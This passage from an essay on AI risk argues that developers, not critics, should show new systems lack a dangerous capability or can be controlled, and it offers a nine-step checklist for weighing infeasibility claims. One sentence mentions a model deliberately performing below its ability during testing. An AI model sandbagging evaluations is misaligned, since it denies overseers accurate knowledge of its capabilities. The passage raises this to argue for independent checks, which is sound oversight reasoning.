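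A fairer demand is for developers to show that each new system falls well short of C, or that they can control it if it has C. Developers have the system, the test results and the power to stop, which their critics lack. A company that raises money by promising to build superintelligence is also poorly placed to demand that its critics prove superintelligence feasible. Safety cases already put the burden of proof on developers, and Garfinkel mentions licensing, which countries use for drugs, planes and nuclear reactors. Test results can be misleading, especially if a model performs below its ability during testing, so someone other than the developer ought to check them.

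### A checklist

Someone who hears that a dangerous AI capability is infeasible can work through these steps in order:

1. Write down exactly what a system would have to do to have the capability.
2. Find out whether the claim is that it's infeasible in principle, in practice or by a date, or only that one system has failed a test.
3. Check whether the evidence supports that claim or a narrower one.
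4. Estimate the chance that the argument is wrong, and what you'd believe if it were.
5. Remove the capability from the risk argument and see which routes to catastrophe remain.
6. Estimate the residual risk, allowing for substitution, neglect and any protection the capability would have provided.
7. Combine the figures, using the same period and the same definition of catastrophe throughout.
8. For each possible measure, multiply its benefit by the chance that it will be needed, and compare the result with its cost.
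9. Write down what evidence would change your mind, and when you will look again.
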